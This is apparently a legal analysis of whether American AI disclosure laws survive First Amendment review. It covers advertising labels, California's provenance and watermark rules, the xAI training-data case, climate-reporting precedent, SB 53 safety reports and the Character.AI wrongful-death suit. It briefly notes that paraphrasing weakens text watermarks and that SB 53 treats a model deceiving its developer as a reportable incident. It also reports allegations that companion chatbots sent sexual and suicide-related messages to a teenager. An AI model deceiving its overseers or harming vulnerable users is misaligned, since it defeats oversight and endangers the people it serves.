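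The law avoids several problems that defeated the election laws. It covers only businesses selling property or services, so a political cartoonist does not have to label anything. Advertisements for films, games and other expressive works are exempt if the figure appears in the same way in the work itself. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that only carry an advertisement are also exempt, and a separate clause preserves Section 230. Advertisers can choose their own wording, which lightens the burden but leaves them unsure what counts as conspicuous. In *Zauderer*, Justice White criticised Ohio for a similar lack of detail.

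The state's weak point is its reason for the rule. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty depends on the figure's presence, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone. The law firm MSK quotes the bill's official justification, that unlabelled synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative." That concern hardly fits a coat advertisement with an invented model. *NIFLA* requires a harm that is more than hypothetical, and a court that takes the justification literally may not find one.

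New York could offer better reasons. Shoppers may judge how a coat fits or how a skin cream works by looking at the person using it, and a generated person is not evidence of either. The state could also rely on the Second Circuit decisions that let it inform consumers without first proving deception. A digital figure who merely stands beside a car is a harder case, because the viewer learns nothing about the car from the notice. The Second Circuit has held that consumer curiosity alone cannot justify a required disclosure. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), it blocked Vermont's mandatory label for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the treatment had no discernible effect on the milk.

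### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) goes beyond commerce. It originally covered anyone who produced a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users and made it publicly accessible in California. Each provider has three main duties:

- offer users the option of a visible label, clear and hard to remove, that identifies an image, video or recording as AI-generated;
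- put a hidden disclosure in all such content its system creates, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable;
- provide a free public tool that detects the provider's own hidden disclosures.

These duties do not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue.

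The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start from January to August 2026 and extended the law to other businesses:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers | Optional visible label, mandatory hidden disclosure, detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show users what it says, and not knowingly strip it |
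| 1 January 2027 | Sites offering AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that omits the required disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Embed hidden disclosures by default and give users a choice about including them |

Two weeks after the Act took effect, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that some of the required tools were missing. The legislature then changed the rules with SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment, and revised the duties on detection and provenance. A hobbyist who puts a small image generator online may now have to comply, which makes an undue-burden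 argument more plausible than when the Act covered only large services.

AI Law Wiki's *California AI Transparency Act* identified no constitutional challenge to the Act as of May 2026. The more immediate danger to the Act is a case about California's training-data law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad appeals ruling in that case could undermine other AI disclosure requirements.

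The platform duties also face the Section 230 objection that defeated AB 2655. California could argue that the 2027 rules differ because platforms will only pass on data already in a file, without judging whether a post is deceptive. But platforms will still have to change how they present other people's content, which was part of Mendez's reasoning. An AI provider has a weaker claim to immunity when its own system made an image.

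### How a hidden mark works

Hidden marks are of two main kinds. Provenance data is a signed record attached to a file. An industry standards group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the best-known format, which works roughly as follows:

1. The generator makes an image and computes a "hash," a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the name of the tool and the time.
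3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file.
4. A checking tool recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to verify the signature. If both checks succeed, the record came from that generator and nobody has changed the image since.

A screenshot does not preserve the record, and many websites discard such data when they compress an upload. Providers can therefore also alter the pixels in a faint pattern that software can recognise. California requires a mark that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", which gives providers a reason to use both the record and the pattern.

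Plain text has no pixels to carry a watermark, and people often copy it without its file, so a statistical watermark puts the signal in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a simple version. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing among candidates by their probability. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The sorting changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing.

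Someone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green words. Ordinary writing should contain about half. For a text of n words with g green ones, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

which measures how far the count is from chance. If 140 words out of 200 are green, z is about 5.7, and the odds of that happening by luck are less than one in ten million. Fifteen green words out of 20 give a z of only 2.2, so short passages are hard to classify. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. So does text with only one natural wording, such as a famous quotation, because the software has no real choice to adjust.

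Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, as well as images, audio and video, in a machine-readable way. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, but if a work is evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure can be made in a way that does not spoil it. These rules and California's transparency rules took effect together in August 2026, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced text watermarking the same month. An American statute requiring such watermarking would raise a First Amendment question that a company's voluntary watermarking does not.

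### Whether a mark nobody sees is compelled speech

Compelled speech cases usually involve a message that somebody will read. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court let a New Hampshire couple cover the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Nobody disputed the registration number. A state defending a hidden mark would compare it to that number, which identifies an object and expresses no view. The state could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress require universities that took federal money to give military recruiters equal access. Some law schools would have to send emails announcing the recruiters' visits, but the Court considered that speech incidental to a rule about conduct.

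The comparison suits a statistical watermark, which conveys no message until someone runs a detector, better than it suits provenance data, which contains statements about which company's system made a file and when. Those statements are hard to call invisible, because the same California law also requires providers to supply a tool that shows them to anyone who asks and will require platforms to display them from 2027.

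The food-delivery ruling further weakens the state's position. The Second Circuit found a First Amendment violation even though restaurants would have received the customer data privately. The Supreme Court had said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, that creating and sharing information is speech. Requiring provenance data therefore probably compels speech, though the burden is small because the data is nearly invisible.

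Requiring a text watermark raises an objection that requiring provenance data does not. The watermark adds no statement to the text, but it changes which words the model writes, so the state would have a slight influence over every sentence. In practice the influence may be trivial. Google DeepMind's *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the company's Gemini chatbot and found no meaningful difference in user ratings. A poet who used a model would have a stronger complaint than a customer asking about a refund, because exact wording matters more in a poem.

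### The tool maker and the citizen

An image generator is a commercial product, so a developer that states which system made a picture is stating a fact about its product, much like a country-of-origin label on meat. The developer doesn't have to give up any opinion, since it makes the same statement about every picture. A citizen who posts a picture of a governor, however, is making a political argument, and a required label becomes part of it. *Riley*, the charity-fundraising case, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* suggest that strict scrutiny applies to the citizen's label, as the satirists' victories in California and Hawaii illustrate.

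The distinction is blurred because the developer's label ends up on the user's picture. If the state required every generator to stamp "made with AI" across its images, a satirist would face the same label as under AB 2839, except that it would be added when the image was generated. California avoided most of this problem by letting users decide whether to add the visible label. They still cannot refuse the hidden one, but it does not interfere with the satire.

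A challenger could reply that courts should consider the speech the mark is attached to, which often won't be commercial. California's best answer is that whether *Zauderer* applies depends on whose statement the law compels and what that statement describes. The disclosure describes the developer's system, not the picture's subject or truth. That argument is reasonable but untested, and *X Corp.* makes it riskier in California than in New York. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to reports on how social networks moderate content, whereas the Second Circuit, in *Volokh v. James* (2025), found *Zauderer* review appropriate for a law requiring networks to publish their moderation policies.

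### Anonymous authors

Another objection to AI labels rests on the right to speak anonymously. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at public meetings in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible, and its elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her, seven to two. It said that anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation and that authors may include or leave out their names, as they may any other part of a document's content.

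A visible label reading "made with AI" identifies nobody, so it does not expose a speaker to retaliation as the name requirement in *McIntyre* could. But the Court also rejected Ohio's argument that the name would help voters judge the leaflet. It held that giving voters additional relevant information does not justify making a political writer include something she would rather omit. That reasoning applies directly to a citizen's AI label, because the state's simplest reason for the label is also that viewers would find it useful. Ohio's interest in preventing fraud did not justify its rule either, because the rule covered truthful leaflets and the state had separate laws against false ones.

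Hidden data is closer to a name on a leaflet because it could help identify who made a file. The disclosure in SB 942 includes a time, a date and a unique identifier. If the provider keeps records of who made each file, it could match the identifier to an account, and a court could order it to do so. SB 942 addresses part of this risk by forbidding the detection tool to reveal "personal provenance data," which covers personal information and unique details that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. It also forbids providers to retain such data from files that people submit for checking.

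Those safeguards cover the detection tool but not the provider's own records of what its users generate. AB 853 excluded information in a digital signature from the definition of personal data, even though it defines a signature as identifying "the user or entity" vouching for the content. An anonymous critic of a local sheriff could fairly ask for a firmer guarantee of anonymity. A statute would be safer if it required disclosing only that AI made the file and which system was used, since a unique identifier adds little for an ordinary viewer.

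### The argument over blanket labels

FIRE objects that broad labelling would make unlabelled fakes more credible. A law that covers harmless content is also hard to justify. Under strict scrutiny, a state would have to explain why an AI-made birthday card, which deceives nobody, needs a label.

Supporters reply that breadth is an advantage because a rule for all AI images does not single out politics, favour flattering fakes or require officials to decide what is deceptive. People may also have an interest in knowing where a picture came from even when it is harmless, much as New York says shoppers have an interest in knowing how a seller set a price.

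Each side describes a different legal requirement. A law that covers all AI content looks more neutral but fits the harm less closely. The argument that labels inform consumers is enough under Zauderer review, at least in the Second Circuit. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that labels prevent a serious harm, which depends on how labels affect the people who see them.

### What labels do to viewers

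In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested several labels on misleading AI-generated images in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that accompanied the image, but labels saying only that AI had generated the content had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. A state could cite the study as some evidence that even a neutral label works against deceptive images, while a challenger could cite it as evidence that the label may not slow their spread.

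Results differed for persuasive text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, even though more than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it.

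The two studies are compatible. A picture is offered as proof that something happened, so learning that AI made it weakens the proof, whereas the strength of an argument about college sport depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. A state cannot use the Gallegos study to show that labels protect voters from AI persuasion, but it can use the study to show that labels inform readers about authorship, since nearly all of them understood the label.

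In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many people who had been specifically warned beforehand that the video was fake still relied on it when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning. The three experiments were small, with fewer than 700 participants in all, but they suggest that labels do not fully prevent the harm deepfakes cause. In court, that weakens the case for requiring labels but strengthens the argument that a label is an inadequate substitute for a ban.

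In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi found that labeling a headline AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, 2024). The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling it false. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the whole item without supervision. A blanket label would therefore make truthful speakers somewhat less credible, and a court weighing the law's fit should count that burden.

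Older research on a different kind of label supports FIRE's prediction about unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines and left others unmarked. In an experiment with 5,271 participants, those who saw the warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a control group did. A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, found the same pattern in decisions about sharing. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. An AI label does not mark content as false, so the result may not fully apply. But it does suggest a remedy, which California's camera rule resembles. If genuine photographs carry proof of their origin, viewers no longer have to rely on the absence of an AI label as evidence that a picture is real.

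In a 2024 experiment at New York University, Scott Brennen and colleagues showed about 1,000 people advertisements for fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers based on state laws. The disclaimers lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the advertisement. This finding supports the complaint of the Montana committee whose mailers would have had to carry a notice about false appearances. The effect also gives dishonest campaigns a motive to leave the label off, which puts campaigns that obey the law at a disadvantage.

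## Disclosures about the model: xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

An AI label describes one picture or one price. Other laws make developers publish information about the model itself, such as what data it was trained on or how they guard against disasters. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has become the test case. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block it. A trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Nine days earlier, the same court had decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a dispute over climate reports. That ruling is the circuit's fullest account so far of where factual reporting ends and compelled opinion begins.

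### What developers must publish

A generative model learns patterns from large collections of text, images or other material. AB 2013 requires its developer to post a "high-level summary" of those datasets online. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law blog's long extract from the trial judge's order, lists twelve topics that the summary must address. They fall into three groups:

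- where the data came from: the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it collected them and when it first used them;
- what the data contain: the number of data points (a range will do), their types, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- what the developer did with them: how the data serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

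AB 2013 applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). It covers companies of any size but exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. The Act contains no penalty of its own, but a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

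The summaries published so far, including xAI's, are quite general. OpenAI's groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. An illustrator can learn from these summaries what kinds of data a company used and roughly when it collected them, but cannot look up whether a particular drawing was included.

### xAI's objections

xAI argues that the Act compels it to speak about how it builds Grok, so California must satisfy strict scrutiny. It also says that the Act is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap.

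xAI also argued that California wanted to change what its models say by pressuring the company over the data used to train them. As evidence, it cited a legislative analysis of the bill that included a supporter's complaint about training data full of biases.

Two of xAI's arguments are in some tension. It told the court that the disclosures might have no value to consumers, but it also says that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Both could be true, because an engineer at a competing laboratory can learn more from a list of sources than a customer can. But the trade-secret argument weakens as the summary becomes more general, and California says xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish.

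### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, denied the preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech, because *X Corp. v. Bonta* would require strict scrutiny if they were not.

The Ninth Circuit has treated some disclosures as commercial because they inform the parties to "actual or potential" transactions. Bernal thought AB 2013's training-data summaries did the same for people choosing between AI models, even though the summaries do not offer anything for sale. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical or scientific data before relying on it. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but he saw that as one of many possible reasons to prefer a model. He also rejected xAI's account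 of the law's purpose, because the remark about bias came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator, and the statute does not dictate what data developers use.

This reasoning is persuasive for xAI, which sells access to its models, but less so for a hobbyist who gives a small model away and must publish the same summary. It also has no obvious limit, since almost any fact about a company might influence some customer.

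Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, the other test for commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements and AB 2013 was "even further afield" from that setting. xAI itself had named *Zauderer* as the appropriate standard, and Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find that the disclosures satisfied it.

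His caution is understandable but is in tension with *CTIA v. Berkeley*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* review to a phone-safety notice. His choice of standard mattered because it required California to justify both the value and the extent of the disclosures.

On the first of those points, Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He reached no firm view on the second. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that a narrower law could have achieved California's aim. He also left open whether the state had an interest beyond consumer curiosity. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood required for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him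 faulting the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The lack of evidence therefore counted against xAI at this stage, though at trial it would count against California, which has to justify the law. But in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court said that the burdens at the preliminary-injunction stage track the burdens at trial. xAI can reasonably argue that once it had shown that the Act compelled it to speak, gaps in the evidence about the Act's usefulness should have counted against the state.

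The vagueness claim was weaker. The phrase "high-level summary" is imprecise, but the Act follows it with a detailed list of topics. xAI complained that the Act does not define "dataset," though it used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. It also asked whether the Act covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not said it had any such systems.

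### The appeal

Bernal has paused the trial-court case until the Ninth Circuit decides the appeal, No. 26-1591. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November 2026, ten days after the hearing. AB 2013 remains in force. The panel will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but it may have to say which test applies.

At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question exposes the weak point in Bernal's reasoning about commercial speech and a weakness in how California has presented its interest. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state relies on the importance of transparency to the public, which is close to saying that people would like to know.

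Outside groups have offered the court more specific reasons. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, compares the summary to an ingredient label and argues that it serves consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers and AI-policy organisations told the court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data. One of their examples is benchmark contamination, in which a model's score on a standard test overstates its ability because the questions were in its training data.

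The contamination example may be California's best. A customer who compares two models by their test scores can be misled if one of them was trained on the answers, so disclosure would help prevent deception, the purpose the Court originally approved in *Zauderer*. But the Act does not specifically require developers to disclose whether they trained on test questions, and a general statement that a developer used "public internet data" would not reveal that it had.

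In its brief *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues for a relaxed constitutional standard for any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products or services. The institute usually opposes government control of speech, so its position shows that not all free-speech advocates oppose the regulators in this dispute. It stresses that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems.

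### Reports about contested categories of speech

The precedent most helpful to xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which another of Musk's companies won. California had required large social-media companies to publish their terms of service and to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The trial court upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the category reports were non-commercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny.

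According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the panel suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. California went further by requiring companies to describe their policies using categories the state had chosen, on what the judges called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." A company that has no policy on "extremism" must say so, and readers may take that as an admission of fault.

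In a second 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children. The questions, which FindLaw reproduces, included whether a product's design could expose children to harmful content or contacts. The court thought this made businesses give opinions about what content is harmful. Businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish them, so the First Amendment can apply to a report even if it is confidential.

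New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act is much like the law California lost. In August 2026, a federal trial court in Manhattan ruled in favour of the New York law in *X Corp. v. James*. The outcomes differ partly because trial judges in New York must follow the Second Circuit's more lenient decision in *Volokh v. James*. The same required report can therefore face the most lenient test in New York and the strictest in California. Until the Supreme Court settles the conflict, a developer that wants to challenge a disclosure duty has good reason to prefer suing in California.

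AB 2013 falls between the two California laws that failed and an ordinary product label. It requires developers to disclose information about their own products, but not to give an opinion. However, the state chooses the topics, and AI companies and artists fiercely dispute some of them, such as copyright. Those disputes help xAI if a controversial topic is enough to invalidate a disclosure requirement, but they help much less if the required statement itself must be disputed.

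### The climate cases: *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*

California passed two climate-reporting laws in 2023. SB 253 applies to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and requires them to report their greenhouse-gas emissions in three classes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines them:

- Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries.
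- Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 emissions come from everyone else in its chain of business, such as suppliers and customers.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

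The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. They argued in a later motion, quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, that the laws made companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change." Judge Otis Wright refused a preliminary injunction in August 2025. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, he found the emissions reports "purely factual and uncontroversial" and thought the risk reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal in a one-page order that gave no reasons.

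The full decision came on 9 November 2026. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the opinion, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The court let California require Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

Nguyen classified Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they state facts about emissions from the company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions." WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of the reports to "product warnings in capital markets," since high emissions may indicate lower returns for an investor. Companies did not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

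She then applied intermediate scrutiny. The reports passed that test, which is harder than *Zauderer*, so she did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. The court accepted two interests as substantial: giving investors information that companies already have, and reducing emissions. It credited studies in which mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It also rejected the argument that California should have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself. But California failed to establish a third interest, preventing misleading claims by companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone.

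Scope 3 reports also consist of numbers rather than opinions, but they did not qualify as commercial speech because they concern what Nguyen called "diffuse third-party conduct" and have too little connection to the reporting company's own operations and dealings with investors. Under strict scrutiny, California could not show that the requirement was necessary. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and customers or use industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough. Voluntary reports or the state's own estimates would restrict less speech. California also had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

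SB 261 failed for a different reason. It required companies to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their business plans. The court called some of this content "subjective ideological assessments." It treated the reports as non-commercial speech and held that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

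A disclosure is therefore safest in the Ninth Circuit if it reports a fact about the company's own operations that matters to someone dealing with the company. The boundary of those operations is unclear. The court allowed reports of Scope 2 emissions, even though they come from a power station the company doesn't own. It probably did so because the company buys and uses a measurable amount of electricity, whereas a supplier's emissions are harder to trace to any one customer. That doesn't fully explain the distinction, because a company also buys steel in measurable amounts, and the emissions from making that steel fall in Scope 3.

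The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it cannot, California could lose the reports that the Ninth Circuit approved. Either side could also ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

*Sanchez* should help California against xAI, since a training-data summary reports facts about how a company made its own product. Other people produced most of the data, but the developer itself used it, so the data is more like electricity a company buys than like a supplier's emissions. xAI can answer that it may have to guess about material it collected from millions of websites, but this is not a strong answer because AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose whether a dataset includes a kind of material, not how much of it. California's larger problem is evidence, because in *Sanchez* it had studies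 showing that the reports had an effect, while Bernal was unsure how useful the training-data summaries would be.

### Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

California's SB 53 has applied to the most capable models since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk." This includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. These developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

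The classification below is an inference from the climate and social-media cases, not a holding about either statute.

| Duty | What it asks for | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details of a released model, such as its intended uses | Facts about the product | Scope 1 and 2 reports, probably valid |
| Safety framework | The company's own policies, on topics the state chooses | Existing moderation policies, which *X Corp.* suggested a state could require |
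| Risk assessment: tests and results | Facts about the company's own work | Scope 1 and 2 reports |
| Risk assessment: conclusions about catastrophe | Prediction and judgment | SB 261's climate-risk reports, probably invalid |
| Incident report | A past event, sometimes with a judgment about its seriousness | Mostly Scope 1 and 2 reports |

SB 53's framework requirement looks fairly safe from constitutional challenge. It requires developers to disclose facts about themselves, such as how they protect their models from theft and who must approve a release. A challenger would argue that SB 53 makes developers organise their policies around the state's idea of catastrophe, just as California once made social networks organise theirs around "extremism." The comparison is imperfect because SB 53's definition concerns deaths and property damage, not the acceptability of anyone's speech. Customers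 and investors also have an obvious interest in whether a product could cause a disaster.

Risk assessments are the most exposed to constitutional challenge. Suppose a developer tests its model on a set of questions about making pathogens, and the model answers 40% correctly. The score is a fact, but whether the model could help an amateur build a weapon is a prediction about what future users could do in uncertain conditions, and experts disagree about it. In *Sanchez*, the court treated predictions about climate risk as non-commercial speech, and in *NetChoice*, the court objected to making businesses give opinions on risks to children.

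A state defending the duty could argue that SB 53 requires developers to summarise assessments they have already made under their own frameworks, so it does not force them to form a view. This argument is reasonable but risky, because the law also requires developers to have a framework for making those assessments. The state's better argument is that the assessments concern the developer's own product and draw on engineering tests, whereas SB 261 required companies to address politics, lawsuits and public opinion. An engineer's estimate of the load a bridge will bear is also a prediction, but few people would call it ideological.

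SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries have a weaker link to commerce, since customers cannot buy an unreleased model. The state would have to rely on investors, as California did in *Sanchez*, or persuade a court that regular reports to a safety agency belong to a different legal tradition from compelled public statements. *NetChoice* makes the second argument harder in the Ninth Circuit, though that case concerned judgments about harmful content rather than control of dangerous equipment.

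Incident reports are easier to defend because they mostly describe what happened. If thieves copied a model and someone died as a result, the developer would report the event and its date. But California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer must judge whether that has occurred. An incident may also begin with a customer's misuse of the model. A challenger could compare this to Scope 3 emissions reporting, although a developer doesn't need industry averages to report a known event involving its own product.

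If strict scrutiny did apply to the risk conclusions, California would have one advantage it lacked when defending Scope 3 disclosures. It could estimate suppliers' emissions from public data, but it cannot easily test an unreleased model that it has no access to. In *Sanchez*, however, the court named direct regulation of emissions as a less restrictive alternative to SB 261 because it would burden less speech, even if it cost companies far more. On the same reasoning, a court could strike down a duty to publish risk conclusions and name mandatory security measures as the less restrictive alternative, a result developers may not like.

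Even the factual duties would need supporting evidence if a court applied intermediate scrutiny. In *Sanchez*, the court accepted that a state may use disclosure to change companies' behavior as well as to inform investors, but it had studies of companies that had reported their emissions. SB 53 is less than a year old and covers only a few developers, so comparable evidence about safety practices will take time to gather.

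Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. For risk assessments, a statute could require the developer to list the tests, who ran them, the results, and what it changed before release. Readers could then draw their own conclusions about the danger. But people outside the field may learn little from a list of scores, and the developer, which knows the model best, would no longer have to say whether it thinks the model is safe.

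## Companion chatbots and whether AI output is speech: Garcia v. Character Technologies

A developer is speaking when it publishes a safety report, but it is less clear whether anyone is speaking when the developer's model answers a user. If nobody is, a state could restrict the answer without meeting most of the First Amendment's tests. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit over a companion chatbot (software that converses like a friend, partner or fictional character), led to one of the first judicial opinions on this question, but the parties settled before any court answered it. New York and California have regulated companion chatbots through notices, safety procedures and limits on content.

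### The lawsuit

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to AI characters, including imitations of celebrities and fictional people. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts his mother Megan Garcia's allegations about what followed. Sewell became attached to characters from the *Game of Thrones* franchise, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

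Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power. She complained about what the characters wrote, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as hesitant noises and a signal that they were "typing."

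Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because the conversations were speech that its users had a right to receive. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the conservative think tank AEI, observes that much precedent supported the company. Judges had repeatedly dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that plaintiffs blamed for a minor's suicide.

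### What Judge Conway decided

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025, but she agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve, and she thought a chatbot company was in a similar position. The company therefore did not have to prove that its chatbots' messages expressed its own views.

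Character Technologies still had to show that the messages generated by its large language model (LLM) were speech. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." They had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining which shared features mattered. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Conway wanted a similar explanation for text that a model generates. Without one, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage."

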